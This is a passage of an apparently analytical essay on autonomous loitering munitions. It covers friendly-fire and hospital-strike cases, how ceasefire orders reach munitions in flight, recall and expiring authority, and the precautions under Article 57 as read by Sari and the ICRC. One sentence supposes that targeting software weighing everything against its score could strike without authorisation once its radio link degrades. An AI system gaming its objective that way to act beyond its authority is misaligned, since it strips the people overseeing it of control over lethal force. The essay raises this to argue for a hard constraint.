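The Patriot case is relevant to radar-hunting munitions such as Harpy. A target profile limited to Iraqi radars should have excluded a Patriot, and might have done better than a pilot who thought he was about to be shot down. But where both sides own the same type of radar, as Russia and Ukraine do with the S-300, the signal identifies the type but not the owner. The planners would then have to rely on the area limit and on keeping their own batteries out of that area.

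### The hospital in Kunduz

A no-strike list can fail to protect a site that is correctly listed. On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list. The crew was supposed to support Afghan forces by attacking a different building, an intelligence compound that the Taliban had seized.

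US Central Command published its findings in April 2016. The gunship had taken off more than an hour early because troops were reportedly under fire, so the crew left without a full briefing and without loading the no-strike entries. In flight, the equipment for sending video and exchanging electronic messages failed. The crew then believed somebody had fired a missile at them and moved further away, which made their targeting system less accurate. When they entered the coordinates of the compound, the system pointed to an open field. They looked for the nearest large building that matched the verbal description and found the hospital.

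The crew and headquarters each still had a chance to notice the mistake. When the gunship moved back towards the city, the system pointed to the correct compound, but the crew stayed with the building they had picked by description. About a minute before firing, they radioed the hospital's coordinates to headquarters, where staff had access to the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched an entry on it. The attack lasted about half an hour.

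Of the four explanations, this was a factual error. The hospital was off limits from the start, but the people aiming the guns did not know this, although others did. The equipment failure resembles the case of a munition that does not receive word of a ceasefire, but here the authorisation had not changed after take-off.

A computer would have been better at checking the target's coordinates against the no-strike list, because it can do so in a fraction of a second and doesn't get distracted. A run-time monitor with the list on board would have blocked fire at the hospital however sure the crew were about the building. Without the list, the monitor could have blocked the attack only if its designers had made it refuse every attack until someone loaded one. Commanders might well resist that rule because it could delay help to troops in danger, which was the reason the gunship left early.

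The crew also had to decide which of two conflicting sources to trust, a set of coordinates or a description. Designers of a munition would have to make that decision in advance. The obvious default is to hold fire until the two agree, which would have saved the hospital in Kunduz.

Whether the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, should be grouped with the Kunduz strike depends on how old the planners' information about the site was and whether the no-strike list they used included the school. A missing or outdated entry is an error that exists before launch, and a crewed aircraft, a cruise missile and a munition that selects its own targets would all act on it in the same way.

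### Turning cases into a rate

Case reports show that a failure can happen and often how, but, like combat videos, they rarely show how often. The Patriot inquiry is an exception because the Defense Science Board counted coalition flights. Patriots shot down two of about 41,000, or roughly one in 20,000. With only two events, the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one in 170,000 to one in 6,000.

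Two of the Patriots' eleven engagements, almost one in five, were against their own side. The other nine were against ballistic missiles. Counted per flight, the same errors come to one in 20,000, which sounds very low for a system with such serious faults. This is the problem of ten targets among a thousand vehicles on a larger scale.

Neither figure applies to another war with fewer friendly aircraft or better radios. For Zaporizhzhia, even a rough rate cannot be estimated, because the number of autonomous drones Russia has launched there is not public. The drones came in waves, and investigators have recovered only some of them.

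The quality of an inquiry also depends on who was hit. The British board had the Tornado's data recorder, its wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses, because attacker and victim were allies and both wanted an explanation. The Defense Science Board still found that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine has the wreckage but not the order, which Russia holds. In Libya, apparently nobody investigated individual strikes. The documented record therefore likely overrepresents friendly fire and underrepresents strikes on the other side's civilians.

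### No documented case of a weapon pursuing its own goal

No weapon in these cases is documented to have pursued a goal against its instructions. The Patriot applied the criteria its programmers had given it, and a crew launched the missile. People chose the targets in Kunduz and in the attack on the Patriot radar. The Kargu-2, whatever mode it was in, reportedly attacked its users' enemies. The Molniya flew to the petrol station its operators had chosen and crashed as it approached.

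This is only weak evidence that such a failure is unlikely, because at most two of these weapons, the Molniya and the Kargu-2, used learned software to select a target. The others could not have learned a wrong goal.

Investigators could use unexploded drones like those in Zaporizhzhia to tell a wrongly learned goal from a navigation fault. If a drone's memory holds both its planned route and the types of object it was trained to attack, they can compare these with where it came down. A drone found well away from its route, beside an object of one of those types, would be worth a closer look. It would be the first serious candidate for a wrongly learned goal if its flight log also showed that it left the route while its position data were correct.

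## Stopping weapons already in the air when a ceasefire begins

None of those cases involved a weapon acting on an order that had changed since launch. Loitering munitions are more exposed to such changes than most weapons because they can stay in the air long after the crew loses contact with them. Suppose negotiators agree at 16:50 on a ceasefire from 17:00. The example munition took off at 16:30 with authority to attack until 18:00, and its radio link failed at 16:45. For the first hour of the ceasefire, it can attack any suitable vehicle in its box without breaking a limit stored on board. After its authority expires at 18:00, it has enough fuel to fly for another half-hour.

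### From the negotiators to the munition

A ceasefire order passes through several hands on its way to a munition, and it can go wrong at each handover.

| Handover | Delay or loss | Misreading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negotiators to governments | A government wants to approve the text before acting on it | The two sides understand the start time or the area differently |
| Governments to high command | Leaders announce the ceasefire before they issue an order | Officers take the announcement for the order |
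| High command to regional headquarters | Staff need time to turn a political text into rules of engagement | "No attacks" becomes "no launches" |
| Headquarters to launch crew | The crew has moved or lost its communications | The crew applies the order only to munitions still on the ground |
| Crew to munition | Jamming, hills or distance block the signal | The software cancels the current dive and goes back to searching |

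All of this has to happen within the ten minutes of notice. If the first four handovers take 90 seconds each, the crew receives the order at 16:56. If they take three minutes each, the crew receives it at 17:02, two minutes after the ceasefire begins.

The last misreading in the table is realistic because Harpy already goes back to circling when it aborts a dive on a radar that has gone silent. After a ceasefire, the same response would leave the munition free to attack something else a few minutes later. Designers therefore need one command that stops an attack and another that ends the mission.

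The crew also can't tell whether a recall has worked unless the munition sends a confirmation, which can also get lost. At 17:00 a commander may honestly report that the unit has recalled all its munitions without knowing how many received the message.

The risk grows with the number of munitions in the air. If a munition comes across a suitable vehicle once every two hours on average, the example munition has about a 39% chance of striking during the first hour of the ceasefire. If 20 munitions in the same situation are still in the air at 17:00, at least one will almost certainly strike. Even if each had only four minutes of authority left, the chance of at least one strike would be about 50%.

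### Four remedies and their costs

The obvious remedy is a recall message. It takes little effort, lets the munition keep working until the last moment, and allows the crew to recover a reusable model. But it needs a working link when the crew sends it. The example munition lost its link at 16:45, so a recall sent at 16:56 would not reach it.

Expiring authority reverses the burden. The munition may attack only for a set period after each renewal by radio, so the crew can end its permission by sending nothing. Let N be the notice between the agreement and the ceasefire, D the time the order takes to reach the crew, and W the length of each renewal. If the crew stops renewing as soon as the order arrives, the last authority lapses no later than D + W after the agreement. Every munition will then be out of authority in time if

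D + W ≤ N

With ten minutes of notice and six minutes for the order to arrive, each renewal can last at most four minutes. Ten-minute renewals could leave some munitions authorised until 17:06. The example munition would be safe even with ten-minute renewals, because its last one can't have come later than 16:45 and would have lapsed by 16:55.

Short renewal intervals make missions more likely to fail, because each renewal might not get through. If each one has a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others, a munition on ten-minute renewals would keep its authority for the full 90 minutes about two times in three, and one on four-minute renewals about one time in three. Sending each renewal several times would deal with random dropouts but not with steady jamming. After a lapse, the munition can hold fire and resume if a renewal arrives later. Holding fire during a lapse has to be a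 hard constraint, because software that weighs everything against its score could score higher by striking without asking once the link is bad enough.

A fixed expiry needs no radio. The crew sets the period before launch and nobody can extend it. The same inequality applies, with W now the time from launch to expiry, because a crew might launch a munition at 16:55, just before the order arrives. A four-minute expiry would satisfy the inequality, but at 190 km/h the munition would cover less than 13 km in that time, barely enough to reach and cross the box. The parties could instead keep the 90-minute authority and give more notice. To be sure that every munition had expired, they would have to agree at 16:50 on a ceasefire from 18:26, and the artillery could keep firing for the extra 86 minutes.

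Commanders could ease this trade-off by shortening the expiry once talks look likely to succeed. They could also stop launching munitions that might stay in the air longer than the notice they expect to get of a ceasefire. Both measures require someone to tell commanders how the talks are going, which negotiators may be reluctant to do.

The remaining remedy is for the munition to destroy or disable itself. The CCW's landmine treaty, *Amended Protocol II* (UNMAS, 1996), distinguishes self-destruction, in which a mechanism automatically destroys the munition, from self-deactivation, in which a component such as a battery runs out irreversibly and leaves it inoperable. Either needs a trigger. If the trigger is the end of the munition's authority, the munition can't keep circling armed after 18:00, but the strike at 17:20 still happens. If the trigger is ten minutes without contact, the effect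 is the same as expiring authority, except that the crew can't reverse it.

A munition that self-destructed at 17:10 would also explode over the front line ten minutes into a ceasefire, and the troops below might reasonably take the explosion for an attack. Self-deactivation is quieter but leaves explosives on the ground for someone to clear. Unlike a mine, a munition in flight has to come down somewhere, so planners need to choose a place away from people before launch.

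| Remedy | Latest time the example munition could strike | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall message | 18:00, because the message can't arrive | Useless without a link |
| Authority renewed every ten minutes | 16:55 | Missions lost whenever the link fails |
| Fixed expiry four minutes after launch | 16:34 | Almost no time to search |
| Self-destruction after ten minutes without contact | 16:55 | Munition lost for good, and debris or an explosion below |

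Recall and expiring authority work well together because recall takes seconds to stop the munitions that are still in contact, and expiry stops the rest a few minutes later. Self-destruction is better suited to ending a flight than to enforcing a ceasefire.

### Blocked and forged messages

The military objection to expiring authority is that it gives the enemy an easy defence. If a munition stops attacking when it receives no signal, the enemy only has to block the radio link. Ukrainian and Russian designers added machine vision to their drones so that jamming would not stop an attack, and they would be unlikely to welcome a rule that made jamming effective again. Forged messages are also a danger. A false recall would disarm a munition whose link was working, and a false renewal could keep one armed after its own side had stopped fighting.

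Authentication is a good defence against forged messages. The crew attaches to each message a code calculated from the message and a secret key, and the munition accepts only messages whose code it can verify. If the message also includes the time, the enemy can't record a genuine one and reuse it later. Short renewals limit the damage if the enemy does obtain a valid message, because it would expire within a few minutes.

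Authentication can also fail, for example when a crew uses yesterday's key. The munition may then reject a genuine recall and stay armed. Rejecting a genuine renewal would instead make it stop attacking, which is another reason to prefer renewals where a wrong strike would be worse than a missed one.

Blocking is harder to counter, because no code can get through a blocked channel. Longer renewal periods make jamming less effective, but by the inequality above they also lengthen the time in which a munition can break a ceasefire, so a commander has to choose between the two risks. If a munition is hunting radars deep in enemy territory, contact may be impossible for the whole flight. Authority that expires without renewal would then amount to a ban, and a fixed expiry with longer notice seems better. Near a town, or when a ceasefire may be coming, losing some attacks to jamming seems acceptable.

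Another problem with the objection is that jamming can endanger the enemy's own troops once a ceasefire is due. If the munitions rely on recall alone, an enemy that is still jamming at 16:56 blocks the message that would protect them. Negotiators could therefore ask both sides to leave the recall channels clear as soon as they agree to the ceasefire, although each side would have to trust the other not to use the clear channels for anything else.

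### The Treaty of Ghent and the last shots of 1815

Navies had this problem long before radio. American and British negotiators signed a treaty ending the War of 1812 at Ghent on 24 December 1814, when news crossed the ocean by sailing ship. Article 1 of the treaty (National Archives, *Treaty of Ghent*) required all hostilities by sea and land to stop as soon as both parties had ratified it. The Battle of New Orleans, on 8 January 1815, was therefore fought after the treaty was signed but before it required anyone to stop fighting.

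Article 2 required both governments, immediately after ratification, to send out orders to cease hostilities. To allow for distance, it also set a period for each region, after which either side had to give back any ship it captured there.

| Region | Days after ratification |
| --- | --- |
| North American coast from 23° to 50° north, and the Atlantic as far east as 36° west | 12 |
| Rest of the North Atlantic, British and Irish Channels, Gulf of Mexico, West Indies | 30 |
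| North Seas, Baltic, Mediterranean | 40 |
| South Atlantic as far as the latitude of the Cape of Good Hope | 60 |
| Rest of the world south of the equator | 90 |
| Everywhere else | 120 |

The treaty ended hostilities everywhere at ratification, and these periods only settled who kept the ships that captains captured before they could have heard the news. Modern negotiators could likewise set one start time for everybody and agree in advance how to treat strikes by munitions that were already out of contact. For example, they could require compensation for such a strike without treating it as the end of the ceasefire.

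The American sloop Peacock left New York on 23 January 1815, a month after the treaty was signed, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Peacock (Sloop-of-War)*. The United States ratified the treaty on 18 February, according to Scriptorium's *Concluding Operations*. On 30 June, 132 days later, Peacock met the Nautilus, a smaller brig of the British East India Company, in the Sunda Strait off Java. The strait is south of the equator, so the 90-day period had ended six weeks earlier, and even the longest period in the treaty was over.

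Peacock's commander, Lewis Warrington, heard about the peace from the enemy. According to the USS Constitution Museum's *A Parting Shot* (2015), the captain of the Nautilus had just received official confirmation and sent an officer across with it. The British sailors whom Warrington detained said they could prove it with President Madison's proclamation. Warrington hesitated, then ordered the Nautilus to lower its flag. When its captain refused, Peacock opened fire and killed or wounded fifteen people. Warrington returned the ship the next day, and an American court of inquiry later cleared him.

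Accounts differ on why he fired. The Naval History and Heritage Command says he suspected a ruse, which was plausible because a weaker ship could protect itself by claiming the war was over. Peacock itself was flying British colours as a trick. The USS Constitution Museum instead portrays him as wanting a fight and acting to get one. Whatever his motive, he could probably have kept the brig under his guns while he examined the proclamation, since Peacock had 22 guns to the brig's 14.

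If a munition obeyed any message announcing a ceasefire, the enemy could disarm it by sending a false one. If it ignored every message from outside its own chain of command, it could attack after hostilities had ended, as Warrington did. The parties could give a neutral commission the means to send an authenticated stop signal that both sides' munitions accept. Neither side would then have to believe its enemy, but both would have to trust the commission with the power to disarm them. Warrington's authority had no end date, so it lasted until he believed someone who told him it was over. A munition's authority could instead expire at a fixed time, so that ending it would not depend on trusting a message.

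### Mines that have to become harmless

Sea mines raised the same difficulty, because a drifting mine cannot receive an order to stop when a war ends. Article 1 of the *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907, text from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) comes close to an authorisation that expires. It forbids unanchored contact mines unless their design makes them harmless within an hour of the minelayer losing control of them. This limit applies whether or not anyone has agreed to stop fighting.

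The example munition lost its link at 16:45, so the rule would make it harmless by 17:45, 15 minutes before its programmed expiry but 45 minutes into the ceasefire. The one-hour limit, which was short for a war at sea in 1907, is long for a weapon that can cross its whole box in three minutes, and much too long for a ceasefire with ten minutes' notice.

The same article forbids anchored mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes that do not become harmless once they have missed. A munition in the air could follow fairly close equivalents of both rules by making its warhead safe when it leaves its box and after a failed attack.

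The convention's other articles weaken it considerably. It applies only between its parties, and only if every state in the war is a party. States without suitable mines undertook only to convert their stock "as soon as possible". The convention also covers only weapons at sea, so it is a precedent for loitering munitions but does not legally govern them.

The CCW's 1996 landmine protocol goes further and limits how often the mechanism may fail. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. These limits apply to anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance, for instance by artillery or aircraft, and to hand-laid ones outside marked and guarded areas. For anti-vehicle mines delivered from a distance, UNMAS's text of the protocol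 requires similar mechanisms only "to the extent feasible" and sets no failure rate. States could also declare that they needed up to nine years to comply.

If 10% of the mines fail to self-destruct, the back-up may fail in at most 1% of those to keep the overall failure rate within one in a thousand. Testing the two mechanisms separately would take about 30 trials of the self-destruct mechanism and 300 of the back-up, all without a failure, to support these rates at the usual 95% confidence for each. Testing them together would take about 3,000. Separate tests are enough only if the mechanisms fail independently. They would not if both relied on the same clock, because a stopped clock would disable both.

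With a 10% failure rate, an average of two of the 20 munitions still in the air at 17:00 would carry on. With a failure rate of one in a thousand, the chance that any carried on would be about 2%. The protocol's time limits, which are set in days, are of no use for a weapon with two hours of fuel, but its maximum failure rate and independent back-up would both transfer well. The December 2025 draft under discussion in Geneva calls for a way to deactivate or self-destruct but sets no maximum failure rate.

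The 1907 convention also requires states to report the danger zones of anchored mines they no longer watch over, as soon as military needs permit. The 1996 protocol requires them to clear or disarm minefields without delay after active hostilities end. A side with munitions out of contact at 17:00 could similarly tell the other side which boxes they are in and when the last authority lapses. This would reveal where it had planned to attack, but it would let people take cover and make a strike at 17:20 look less like bad faith.

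### Notice and breach under the Hague Regulations

The general law of ceasefires on land predates these weapons. Under the Hague Regulations (National Security Archive, 1907), an armistice suspends military operations by mutual agreement, either everywhere or between certain forces "within a fixed radius". The parties must notify the competent authorities and the troops "officially and in good time". Hostilities stop immediately after the notification or on the date fixed.

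Whether a ceasefire starts on notification or at a fixed time matters when a munition is out of contact. If it starts at a fixed time, a strike at 17:20 breaks it even if neither the crew nor the munition had received notice. If it starts on notification, lawyers have to decide who must be notified. The regulations mention troops, so notifying the launch crew at 16:56 would presumably be enough, and the crew could not argue that the munition had never received the notice. The regulations don't define "good time", but ten minutes' notice would be hard to defend if the parties knew that some weapons could be out of contact for an hour.

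Governments have disagreed before about when a ceasefire takes effect. In August 1898 the United States and Spain signed a protocol suspending hostilities "upon the conclusion and signing", with notice to commanders as soon as possible. Spain later argued that the suspension took effect on signature, while the United States argued that it did so only when commanders received the notice. The fate of Manila, which had capitulated, depended on the answer. Levie (1956), in *The Nature and Scope of the Armistice Agreement*, blames the dispute on careless drafting.

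Levie also records that some older armistices started at different times in different areas, because word took time to travel. He thought modern communications had made this unnecessary. He was probably right about armies with radios, but jamming can now keep a ceasefire order from reaching the weapons themselves in time.

Under the regulations, a serious violation by one of the parties entitles the other to denounce the armistice and, in urgent cases, to resume fighting at once. A violation by private persons "acting on their own initiative" entitles the injured side only to demand their punishment and, if necessary, compensation. The regulations don't specify whether a soldier counts as a private person. The American army's manual of land warfare once excluded soldiers, but Levie reports that its successor includes any soldier who acts on his own responsibility. He thinks this fits the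 rule's original purpose of separating official acts from unofficial ones.

A government would have a poor argument if it said that its munition acted on its own initiative. A munition is not a person and cannot be punished, and a commander had authorised this one to attack until 18:00. The strike at 17:20 was an official act that the government failed to call off. The better defence is that a single strike by a weapon out of contact is not "serious", a word the regulations leave undefined. Levie suggests that parties list in the agreement which breaches they would regard as serious, and strikes by munitions launched before the agreement would be a natural item for such a list.

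This defence would weaken with repeated use. Under the American manual, the other side may infer a government's consent to individual breaches if it persistently fails to punish them. By the same reasoning, a government could plausibly call the first late strike an accident, but not the fifth if it had kept launching munitions whose authority to strike lasted longer than the notice period.

Levie reads modern practice as allowing a party to do anything during an armistice that the agreement doesn't expressly forbid. An agreement that bans only attacks would therefore let an armed munition keep circling over the front line as long as it held fire. Troops underneath can't see whether its authority to attack has lapsed, so they may shoot at it. It would be safer for the agreement to forbid armed munitions in the air after a stated time, which both sides could check by sight.

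### Ukraine, Lebanon and Iran in 2026

The ceasefires of 2026 were messier than the one discussed so far, which has a single start time that both sides accept. On the evening of 4 September, Ukrainian units were reported to have orders to observe a ceasefire along the line of contact from midnight until 23:59 on 8 September, and to open fire only in response to Russian actions. Nobody yet knew whether Russia would reciprocate. By the next evening, according to Militarnyi's *Ceasefire on Front Lines Not in Effect* (2026), the Ukrainian military was saying that a ceasefire "cannot be unilateral or asymmetrical" and that its troops were carrying out their tasks in full.

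A munition could easily store the times and the line on the map, but "only in response to Russian actions" is harder to program. An officer can make a reasonable judgement about whether a shot 50 km away or a reconnaissance drone counts, how long after a Russian attack a unit may respond, and against what. A programmer would have to settle all of this in advance. The order also seems to have lasted less than a day in practice, so a munition programmed to hold fire until 8 September would soon have been following an order that its own army no longer followed.

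Militarnyi's *Russia Continues Missile and Drone Strikes on Ukraine* (2026) reports a separate promise on long-range attacks. President Zelenskyy said that Ukraine would not carry out air strikes while American envoys were visiting and talks were under way, but that Russia had to stop its own as well. The halt had no set end time and depended on Russia's conduct. After midnight a Russian drone hit a nine-storey block of flats in Boryspil, near Kyiv, and injured two women. Ballistic missiles killed four people in Kamianske.

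In Lebanon, the dispute was partly about who had agreed to what. On 3 June, Israel and Lebanon agreed to implement a ceasefire that required a "complete cessation" of fire by Hezbollah, the armed group fighting Israel. A Hezbollah official said that week that the group would not accept a partial ceasefire. Within hours of the announcement, Lebanese state media reported Israeli drone strikes on roads in the south, according to *Lebanon reports Israeli strikes after truce announcement*, an AFP report on Space War. An earlier ceasefire, due to begin on 17 April, had never taken hold, and each side justified its attacks by accusing the other of violations.

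If a programmer interpreted "complete cessation" literally, a munition would hold fire until someone detected a Hezbollah launch. One rocket from one disobedient fighter would then allow every munition to attack, although the Hague Regulations do not treat the acts of individuals as a reason to resume a war. A false detection would have the same effect, and one of the two air-raid alerts that the Israeli military reported in the north that morning turned out to be a false alarm.

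Some conditions are easier to check. Levie recounts that when the allies made an armistice with France in April 1814, hostilities stopped only where a French commander had told the allied troops opposite that he recognised the new authorities in Paris. Software could verify that condition because it required a definite message from a named person. "The other side has stopped firing" is harder to verify because it depends on the absence of fire over a wide area, and the parties themselves could not agree on whether it was true.

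The war with Iran shows that an official can declare a war over while strikes continue. Space War carried a 3 June headline, "Iran war is over, Rubio says, as strikes continue". A system that searched the news for the end of the war would have found that statement from the American secretary of state.

Expiring authority works better for such terms than any attempt to write them into software, because the munition needs no definition of "complete cessation". Every few minutes, a person who knows the latest order decides whether to renew the authority, and can let it expire if the position is unclear. That person may decide wrongly, and a government that doesn't intend to honour a ceasefire will keep renewing it.

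None of these reports on Ukraine, Lebanon and Iran traces a breach to a weapon that selected its own target. Militarnyi says a drone hit the flats in Boryspil but not how it came to hit them, and the accounts from Lebanon are no more specific. Human decisions explain these strikes at least as well as autonomous targeting does, since the governments and armed groups involved disputed whether a ceasefire applied. To attribute a breach to a munition that had not received the order to stop, investigators would need its launch time, the authorisation stored on board and a record of the last message it received. They would also need evidence that its own side had really tried to stop it.

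## Legal duties after launch

A commander has legal duties after a munition takes off, whether or not a ceasefire is in force. International humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, requires attackers to take precautions up to the moment of the strike. These rules are easiest to apply when the people launching an attack know what they will hit. When a munition selects its own target, nobody knows that in advance, and lawyers disagree about what the law then requires.

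### The precautions in Article 57

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, lists the precautions required in an attack. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and not something specially protected, such as an ambulance. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is protected or that the harm would be excessive. Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the duty to verify is also customary law, so it applies to states that are not party to the protocol.

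"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. An attacker who does everything feasible and still hits an ambulance has not breached the duty to verify. When states negotiated the protocol, British delegates objected that an absolute duty would be unrealistic.

States also differ on how sure an attacker must be. According to Sari, Norway's military manual requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while the French and Spanish manuals require "reasonable certainty". A vehicle with a 15% chance of being protected would pass the Norwegian test, though the attacker would still have to make any further feasible checks. Sari thinks no single threshold can be right, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and on the risk from a mistake. In software, that risk would work much like a penalty weighed against the military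 advantage, though a commander can be stricter than the law and set a fixed limit of 1% on the chance that a target is protected.

### When nobody is watching

Article 57 does not specify to whom it must become apparent that a target is protected. If a pilot sees a red cross on the roof of a vehicle, it is clearly apparent to the pilot. If a munition has lost its radio link, its crew no longer learns anything from its sensors. Headquarters may learn about an ambulance from another drone and have no way to pass on the warning. The munition's software may detect the emblem, but software has no legal duties.

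If the duty to cancel an attack depended only on what the crew knew, an army could escape it by using weapons it can't monitor. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that using an autonomous weapon can't excuse leaving out a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a munition with a video link could do the same job, the commander may have to use that one. The ICRC also wants users to be able to monitor and deactivate these weapons. Where they can't, it wants the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself, with a back-up that deactivates it, but it doesn't accept such a mechanism as a sufficient precaution by itself.

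This turns part of the duty to cancel into a duty to choose the right weapon before launch, which seems the most sensible reading. Its weakness is that where jamming would defeat any munition that needs a communications link, the commander can argue that no alternative an operator could monitor was feasible.

### Sari's argument that verification continues after launch

Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, starts from how armies select targets. In NATO's procedure, political leaders decide which kinds of target forces may attack. Analysts then gather intelligence on particular candidates, others check it, and reviewers decide whether each candidate is a lawful target. A commander approves a prioritised list. Just before the attack, the crew confirms that the object in front of them is the listed target. The process therefore gradually narrows the choice of targets, and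 an autonomous munition takes over only the last part.

Sari divides verification into four elements. The attacker gathers information, assesses how reliable it is, decides whether the object is legally a military objective, and confirms that this is the object the weapon will hit. He calls the last element individuation.

Article 57 requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked". Sari reads this as the actual objects, not the class they belong to. Even though rocket launchers are military objectives, the object a sensor has detected may be a lorry. He finds the same approach in the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. The appeal judges required a separate assessment of each incident and refused to assess attacks by the character of the zone they fell in.

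When the crew launches a munition that will find its own target, there is no object to confirm yet. Sari concludes that the crew can't fully discharge the duty to confirm the target at launch, and that this duty continues until the munition has identified something. The same applies to weighing civilian harm, because nobody can estimate the harm around an unknown vehicle in an unknown place.

Sari illustrates the division of labour with two configurations based on real weapons, Harpy and the Israeli SPICE-250 guided bomb. A pilot normally assigns the bomb's target, but he imagines a version that searches an area for its own target.

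| | Based on Harpy | Based on the SPICE-250 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targets | Hostile radars | Several classes, such as mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery |
| What people decide before launch | The category, the library of radar signals and the certainty required | The categories, their profiles, the certainty required and how to rank several targets |
| What the weapon decides | Which signal matches | Which objects match, which to attack first and whether it is still tracking the same one |
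| Basis for recognition | The radar signal that defines the category | Learned visual features that stand in for the category |

In both cases, people make the legal classification in advance and the weapon performs some or all of the other three elements. The imagined SPICE-250 does much more, and it relies on visual features that may not closely match the legal category. Sari adds that if the weapon adjusted its own profiles, it would be hard to say whether it was applying the human classification or making a new one.

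There are three ways to carry out the legal assessments that remain after launch. A person can make them, which requires a communications link and takes time. The software can weigh civilian harm itself, which Sari considers beyond current AI. Or the designers can program the munition to break off if it detects anything that would require such a judgement, although this gives up many lawful attacks. Only the third option is realistic for a munition out of contact, but it depends on detecting civilians, which the drone detectors tested in simulated dusk failed to do.

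### The Red Cross position

The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and can't delegate this to a machine. Because nobody intervenes once an autonomous weapon is active, the ICRC concludes that people must make this judgement before activating it. It treats each strike as an attack that began when a person activated the weapon. The commander must be satisfied that every possible strike would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes.

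A commander who uses a weapon without being able to predict what will trigger it comes close to what the ICRC calls "blind firing". The ICRC would consider it an indiscriminate attack if a commander activated a munition against troop carriers when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it too.

From this it draws a set of limits that it wants states to put in a treaty:

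- no weapons whose effects a user can't understand, predict and explain, which probably excludes many that use machine learning
- no autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people
- attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships
- limits on duration, area and number of strikes
- use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects
- human supervision, with a way to intervene and deactivate the weapon

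The third limit excludes civilian lorries that soldiers have requisitioned. Such a lorry is a military objective only while it is in military use, and a target profile can't show when that use ends. In a working paper for the Geneva talks that began in August 2026, the ICRC (2026) again recommended the ban on targeting people and the restriction to objects that are military by nature.

Sari argues that if only people may make legal assessments, as the ICRC's principle holds, no autonomous weapon could ever be used lawfully, because one of those assessments can't be made until the weapon has found its target. A few scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not. Sari would therefore drop the principle and ask whether the machine can perform its share well enough. He adds that people must do the verification themselves where it is feasible and where they would do it better,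 other things being equal.

One possible answer, from the ICRC, is that a commander doesn't need to know which vehicle the munition will hit if they know that everything in the box that could match the profile will be a lawful target until 18:00. This could work for an isolated radar site or a stretch of sea containing only warships. It fails where something that isn't a lawful target could enter the box and match the profile, which is why the ICRC wants civilians to be absent.

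In practice, the two views lead to similar results in an empty desert but very different ones on a busy road. The ICRC says that instructions issued before an attack are not a sufficient precaution, and that users should keep gathering information during the attack where feasible. The aid organisation Diakonia also says that the parties can't rely exclusively on earlier estimates of civilian harm. Sari seems right that something remains to be done after launch, but the recognition tests in cloud, snow and darkness suggest that current software often can't do it.

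### States that think existing law is enough

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the Geneva talks asked states in 2025 whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control beforehand.

Russia has opposed any common standard of control. In 2021 it told the group that existing law was sufficient and did not need "to be modernized or adapted" for highly autonomous weapons. In a later submission, it said it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, and that automation helps weapons to be selective and accurate enough to comply with the law. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* adds that Russia holds that each state should decide its own forms and methods of human control.

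JURIST reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms at the November 2026 conference, while most governments maintained that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland and others have taken a middle course. Their draft articles, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, would set prohibitions "on the basis of" existing humanitarian law.

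Sari and the ICRC disagree about how to interpret existing law, so a state that considers that law sufficient could still adopt either reading. In practice, that position leaves the choice to each army, and two armies could then apply the same article to the same munition in incompatible ways.

### An ambulance enters the box

Suppose the crew launches the example munition at 16:00 and soon loses contact. At 16:40 an ambulance built on the chassis of the permitted vehicle class drives into the box to collect a patient. It is 2 km from the hospital, outside the 500 m circle. The recogniser estimates a 0.5% chance that the ambulance is protected, below the commander's limit of 1%, so the munition dives at it.

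In the ICRC's view, the commander went wrong at 16:00 by launching a two-hour flight with a recogniser that might confuse the two vehicles. The box contains a hospital, so ambulances were foreseeable. If an ambulance of this type enters every two hours on average, the chance that at least one enters is about 63% during a two-hour flight and about 12% during a 15-minute flight. The launch would have been unlawful even if no ambulance had come. The treaty the ICRC wants would have prohibited the mission altogether, because there are civilians in the box.

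On Sari's view, the duty to verify still applied at 16:40. The launch might have been acceptable if the people and software together could have distinguished this ambulance from a troop carrier with enough certainty. If they couldn't, the attack's planners failed in their duty. An operator should have looked if the link had been working and there had been time.

A state that relies on existing law alone would ask whether the commander's precautions were reasonable. It might well reach the same conclusion as the ICRC or Sari, but that law would not hold it to any particular flight time, type of target or form of supervision.

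The views also differ if the ambulance instead stops beside a real military vehicle. The vehicle is a lawful target, so the question is whether the harm to the ambulance would be excessive. The ICRC would expect the commander to have considered this before launch. In Sari's view, nobody could have completed that assessment until the munition had chosen its target. Under both views, an operator who sees the ambulance on a working video link must call off the attack if the ambulance is the target or if the harm to it would be excessive.

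### Responsibility for the strike

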